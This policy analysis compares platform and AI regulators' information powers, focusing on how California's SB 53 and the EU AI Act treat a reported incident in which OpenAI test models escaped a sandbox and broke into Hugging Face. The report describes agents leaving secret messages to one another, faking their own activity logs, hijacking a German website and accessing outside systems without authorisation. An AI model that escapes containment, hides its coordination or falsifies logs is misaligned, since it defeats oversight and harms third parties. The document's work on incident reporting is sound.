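Punishing a company that reports its own mistake may discourage others from reporting theirs. Ofcom might never have discovered this error by itself. But the fine was for poor checks and long delays as well as the wrong numbers, and if a regulator excused any error a company later admitted, firms would have little reason to check their data before sending it.

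### The EU's power to see inside platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has largely replaced NetzDG and gives regulators much stronger powers than those used in Germany, Australia or Britain. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission supervises directly.

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission can demand documents, data and explanations, with a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
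| Inspection | Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms |
| Monitoring | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, and order a company to keep documents |
| Article 40: vetted researchers | Researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study risks to society |
| Article 40: public data | Independent researchers can collect data that is already public on the platform |

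The EU AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to request information from developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission can also apply its DSA powers to AI. In January 2026, it used them to order X to keep its internal documents on Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, until the end of the year.

Information requests can work quickly when the possible fine is large. In April 2024 TikTok missed a deadline to give the European Commission its risk assessment for TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission ordered it to produce the document within a day or face fines. TikTok complied, then suspended the rewards in the EU. Australia took more than three years to penalize X for its incomplete answers, although the Commission's request was easier to meet because it was for a single document that TikTok was already supposed to have.

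Article 40 is meant to solve a different problem, that officials may not know what to look for. Companies have voluntarily given researchers access to data and then withdrawn it. X ended researchers' free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

To get internal data under Article 40, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but must then propose an alternative. Applications opened only in October 2025, so the early disputes have been about public data.

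On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), one of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited researchers from collecting the data themselves, and IRIS's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes X's procedure for granting access as full of obstacles. The other breaches were an inadequate public database of advertisements and the sale of blue "verified" checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive because anyone could pay for one.

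Musk dismissed the decision with an obscenity. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul it, alleging a superficial investigation and serious procedural errors. Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) warned that the fine could revive a dispute with Washington over free speech. The free speech objection is fairly weak for researchers' access, because letting someone count public posts doesn't require X to remove them or express an opinion about them.

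In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data, which hampered work on questions such as whether children see harmful content. Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can answer before any ruling.

Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its data-access tools. TikTok said it had given data to almost 1,000 research teams. It also argued that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain which law should prevail. The conflict is real for some data, because even a public post can reveal a person's health or politics. That conflict would justify strict rules on storing and publishing the data, but it doesn't explain why researchers who follow those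 rules should receive incomplete files.

TikTok was more cooperative over another complaint, about its database of advertisements. It promised to show each advertisement in full and to update the database faster. The Commission made these promises legally binding on the day it fined X, and closed TikTok's case without a fine.

### Research that Meta allegedly prevented

All these powers depend on the company having the information. In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had avoided collecting evidence that its virtual reality products harmed children. Two of them testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Jason Sattizahn accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Cayce Savage described leading Meta's research on young people's safety in virtual reality and concluding that the company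 had no interest in making safety a priority (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025).

In 2021, Frances Haugen, then a Meta employee, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. The leak led to hearings in Congress and provided evidence for lawsuits. Witnesses in The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) allege that Meta then had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research.

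A letter released by Senator Blackburn's office draws on documents from the whistleblowers. Researchers were told not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss "dieting or body image concerns", and Meta turned down proposals to study these subjects. When researchers asked why, legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to Meta's reputation.

*The Washington Post*, which first published the allegations, described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn and a second researcher said their boss ordered the recording and notes of this exchange deleted. Meta replied that privacy law could require it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

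Meta denied the wider allegations and called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. A spokesperson said the examples had been selected "to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division, including the safety and well-being of young people.

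That number shows that Meta did not stop all research, but it could still have stopped the studies most likely to find serious harm. The whistleblowers chose which documents to disclose, and a company can have legitimate reasons to be careful about questioning teenagers on their bodies. The reported mention of "regulatory concerns" is the most damaging detail because it suggests that lawyers were worried about what regulators might do with the answers, though it could also refer to the privacy rules that Meta cited over the German interview.

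If the allegations are true, Meta's conduct was harder to detect than Facebook's undercounting in Germany or X's blank answers. A regulator could eventually demand the flagged posts Facebook held and the figures X had but left out, but it cannot obtain the results of a survey that never took place. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to children and other users every year and to pay for an independent audit, but the company still writes the assessment and decides much of what to study for it.

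## US state AI laws and the OpenAI incident they did not cover

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January, but a state official said this one didn't qualify. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so their laws might not cover similar incidents either.

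### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

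| Kind of incident | What happens | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
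| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model also does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

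Only SB 53's deception category covers near misses. If spies copied the weights of OpenAI's most capable model, the law would require OpenAI to report the theft only if someone died or was hurt as a result. The FDA's malfunction rule for medical devices is much broader because it doesn't require an injury.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

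The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

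California's public records law doesn't apply to any of these documents. OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is, but only from developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no such penalty if they ignore it. The maximum is small for a large company, and far below what Tesla could face if it doesn't fully answer NHTSA's questions.

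New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature first passed. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the New York and California laws. Arnold and Llerena also worry that some state laws restrict how officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, which could leave important findings "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Of the three laws, only California's had clearly taken effect when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

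### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and copied some private data. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

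Most of the dates below come from a fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees that models in training have reached the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage on an internal system, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Models regain access to the internet |
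| July 10–12 | Models obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own before OpenAI made the connection. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR found that about 700 AI agents (separate copies of the models, each working on a task) took part.

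OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it had made the connection. If SB 53 had applied and the reporting period had started on July 20, a report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen models reach the internet almost two months earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. A law requiring developers to report unauthorized internet access within 15 days would have required a report by about mid-June, nearly a month before the models reached Hugging Face.

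### Did the breach meet the definition?

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each element of the definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm and do not fit, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The loss-of-control category describes the event best, but it does not cover a break-in that harms only another company's computers and data.

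The remaining category, deception, requires that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena found no public evidence of whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and an agent that tries every available route to an answer isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. According to Mission Local, METR's report in late August found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deception in any ordinary sense, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

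The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

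Their reading is better because the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would serve no purpose if the law exempted everything that happened during a test. KQED also describes a case where the exemption would make sense. A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send a message, and it did. Nobody at OpenAI, by contrast, had asked its models to leave the sandbox.

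Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities make a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and a break-in that causes limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than an event with 50 casualties.

California officials concluded that the law didn't apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to capture "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

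That is true, but there is a reasonable case for the opposite reading, because this was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The law's test is whether the deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe, not whether a catastrophe nearly happened. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The Legislature's findings, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also support a broad reading, since they describe timely reports as essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

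Snow's answer may not be final, because the attorney general enforces the law and has opened an investigation into the breach. But a developer could decide in good faith that the catastrophic-risk condition wasn't met, and this is a serious flaw in a reporting trigger. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need a report to help them work out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it is. SB 53 makes the developer answer those questions first, and requires no report if the developer decides the condition wasn't met.

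The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, because OpenAI's voluntary statement on July 21 already contained more than SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still have needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how quickly OpenAI warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The last question turned out to matter a great deal, and OpenAI did not answer it publicly until August 26.

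One of the models was unreleased, but that was probably not the main reason the laws didn't cover the incident. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK government's AI Security Institute, as saying that most existing AI regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover internal deployment. SB 53 is a partial exception, since developers must state in their reports whether an incident involved internal use. If the models had injured someone, OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting the incident.

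### How the definition became so narrow

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill text on LegiPlex.

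SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local he believes the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. He is probably right, because nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI's controls had failed. But critical harm meant events such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection about catastrophic risk.

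In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to act against the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

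SB 53 was supposed to put that advice into practice, and its early drafts called for collecting much more information than the final text does. The table compares the final text with the July 2025 version, as described in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
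| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Same, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, in amendments the committee proposed | $1 million |

The July version would probably have covered the breach in two ways. First, Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion and lost control of private data, which arguably damaged its property rights. Second, OpenAI could not have avoided the deception category by arguing that the risk of catastrophe was too remote. The lower casualty figure in the final text slightly broadens its definition of catastrophic risk, but this does little to help a regulator learn of problems before anyone is hurt.

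The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups had pushed hard for changes, calling the July definitions "vague and contradictory". They pointed out that a developer can't easily report incidents in systems that other companies run, and that it may not know all the facts within 15 days.

These were fair objections, especially for developers that release their models' weights, but the final text does little to meet them. It still has a 15-day deadline, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as vague as the wording the Chamber disliked. Legislators made fewer incidents reportable but left the trigger vague. They could have made it clearer by listing observable events, such as a model reaching the internet from an isolated test.

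It is hard to attribute particular changes to particular lobbyists. The committee's September analysis says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened it. The advocacy group Encode told CalMatters that Newsom's office also helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). But Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it and argued for a national policy instead.

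Newsom's office has defended the result by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". When he signed it, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year. But according to the committee's analysis, that annual review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only advise the Legislature, and its advice need not cover the list of incidents that developers must report.

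### More incidents outside the law

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another attack, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents.

The German case is the strongest argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, because the public learned of OpenAI's link to the German website from journalists, more than three months after the event. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta deserve some credit for publishing incidents that the law apparently let them keep quiet. But there may be other cases that nobody has found. As KQED pointed out in July, the silence of other developers does not show that their models have stayed in their sandboxes.

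### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, a month after it disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants California's law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development so that models can't get around a developer's internal controls.

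This would be a real improvement. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the definition, which doesn't require an injury. The word "could" means the definition also covers some near misses. Monitoring during training might have helped OpenAI recognize the danger in May.

But the definition is tailored to the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. It wouldn't obviously cover the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a government website, because the model used a form that was open to the public. It also wouldn't cover a model that escaped its sandbox without threatening anyone's confidential information. And monitoring helps a regulator only if the developer must report what it finds, so the proposal would work much better with a matching change to the list of critical safety incidents.

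Critics have mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said expensive monitoring rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made a similar argument against state regulation a year earlier, warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

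The moat argument is weak while the costly duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, since a startup would be exempt. It would be stronger if California extended those duties to smaller companies, as Kimura fears, though he acknowledged that the protections might be necessary anyway.

The Next Web cites a *Business Insider* journalist's cynical interpretation that OpenAI was seeking good publicity, by advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for restraining them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now presented itself as a supporter of SB 53, given its conduct while the bill was being debated. He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to many policymakers.

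Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained more generally that some of the AI companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. California needs reports on models under test whether or not OpenAI benefits from asking for them, so this is a poor reason to reject the amendment. It does justify watching what OpenAI lobbies for when legislators write the details.

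### Is OpenAI following the current law?

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

The complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, but it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

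OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said that a different document, its Preparedness Framework, was the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face breach had just demonstrated.

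OpenAI didn't explain the missing tiers in its reply. It may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. Based on what has been published, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument, at least about loss of control. OpenAI would face up to $3 million in penalties if a court found three violations. The state does not appear to have brought a case.

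The Midas Project could make this complaint because the framework and the model reports are public. Nobody outside the state government can check in the same way whether a developer has failed to report an incident. Even legislators seem not to know. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analyzed SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

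### What California has changed since

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have amended the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to change the law.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Auditors may find incidents that a developer missed or chose not to classify as reportable, but neither law replaces a broader reporting duty.

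California Governor Newsom's administration published its recommendations on November 18. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, had also called on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

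These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over. OES has apparently not disclosed how many incident reports it has received, if any. Its first annual report, covering the period of the Hugging Face breach, could show whether the reporting duty has produced any data.

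## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face breach with the EU, although lawyers disagree about whether the duty covered it. California officials had concluded that their own law didn't require a report. OpenAI filed no report when its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems, and the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

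### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the Act imposes the duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible measures to address them.

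Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

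This definition is broader than California's in some ways. A single death is enough even if the developer never lost control of the model, and property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion. But the harm must already have happened. If agents escaped a sandbox and did no damage, or a thief copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, the developer would probably have nothing to report under this definition.

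The item on fundamental rights is the one whose coverage is hardest to predict. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a model that copied customers' records might cause a serious incident even if it damaged nothing. The Act also doesn't define how much harm to property is "serious". DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition's vague terms.

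A separate duty in Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The EU has postponed its rules for these systems, so for most of them the duty should take effect in practice on December 2, 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives that date for a related obligation.

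### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills this gap in its chapter on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give these deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | First report due within |
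|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model played a part. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 2026, so under the five-day deadline its first report would have been due by July 25.

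Staged reports are a good answer to the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The first report can be brief because others will follow. Later reports should contain much more than the "short and plain statement" that California accepts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what developers must include, such as the chain of events, the model's involvement, the people or organizations affected, and a root cause analysis.

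The Code also requires developers to look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. NHTSA's crash order does not explicitly require carmakers to look for incidents.

The rules are weaker for near misses. The Act never mentions them and the Code mentions them three times, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Developers must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. But they don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office, so most of this information will stay inside the company unless the Office asks for it.

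### What signing the Code changes

A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Non-signatories have the same legal duty but must show compliance another way. They also have more room to argue about what "undue delay" means. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

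Signing the Code matters most for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The Commission's guidelines count them as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines aren't binding. A developer that signed the Code could therefore keep quiet about a breach and argue later that the Act never required a report, though its promise under the Code would make that argument awkward.

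The Commission has tried to make reporting less burdensome for companies. It published a template for the reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The FDA's drug rule offers companies similar reassurance. This should make companies more willing to report when they are unsure whether they have to, although a report could still give the AI Office a reason to investigate.

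### The AI Office's powers

For the first year the Commission had no way to enforce the duty. Since August 2, 2026 it has had these powers, which it exercises largely through the AI Office:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are insufficient or the model may pose systemic risks |
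| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 101 allows the full fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request if the company acted intentionally or negligently. It also covers refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. As a share of turnover, the maximum fine for a bad answer is three times that under the Digital Services Act. X's blank answers in Australia eventually cost it A$650,000, whereas a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for similar conduct.

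According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignored a request, the Commission would first send another, and could impose this fine if the company ignored that one too.

Large fines don't help if the AI Office never discovers that information is missing. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An Article 92 evaluation would only partly do this, because testing a model shows what it can do now, not whether it broke into somebody's server in May. To find that out, officials would need the developer's logs and would have to know which ones to request.

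The power to restrict or recall a model is also of limited use against incidents in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said that a developer can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He suggested that regulators spell out the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

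The AI Office has one formal source of information besides the developers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on another company's model can complain if they think its developer has broken the rules. These companies may notice failures that affect their own products, but they are unlikely to know what happens in a developer's test environment. The channel isn't meant for organizations that a model has attacked, though they would often be the first to know about the attack.

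### The RubyGems incident

In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

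Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI also hadn't filed a report about the German website that its agents hijacked. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the breach it did report was the most serious of the three.

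Hennis thought the report was about the German website, but Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because two lawyers writing in Lawfare also say OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the Code's deadline.

Soares describes a report on RubyGems as "required under the AI Act", which is probably too strong. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the agents harmed nobody. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack that apparently did no serious damage, which would make it a near miss. The agents' use of the German website as an improvised discussion forum is also hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident, and Hennis considers it far from serious harm to property.

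OpenAI may therefore have complied with the Act without telling the AI Office about two incidents that any safety regulator would want to examine. Agents that find a place online to talk to each other without permission are worrying even if the website is worthless. The Commission seems to want companies to take a broader view. In early September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that developers had to be precise about the measures they would take.

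### What the AI Office asked

The Commission sent its first information requests in the last week of August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety: how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that not every developer received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

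In October the Commission was looking into both the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It isn't clear whether the documents included OpenAI's incident report.

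Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Several Chinese companies had too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson cited by Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

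The question about the number of incidents suggests that the standing duty is not working well, because otherwise the AI Office would already have most of the answer. An information request can make up for some of this weakness. For example, the AI Office can ask about all unauthorized access without first deciding whether each case was "serious", and a company that left out an incident would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. But the AI Office thought of asking only after the companies and outside researchers had made some of the incidents public.

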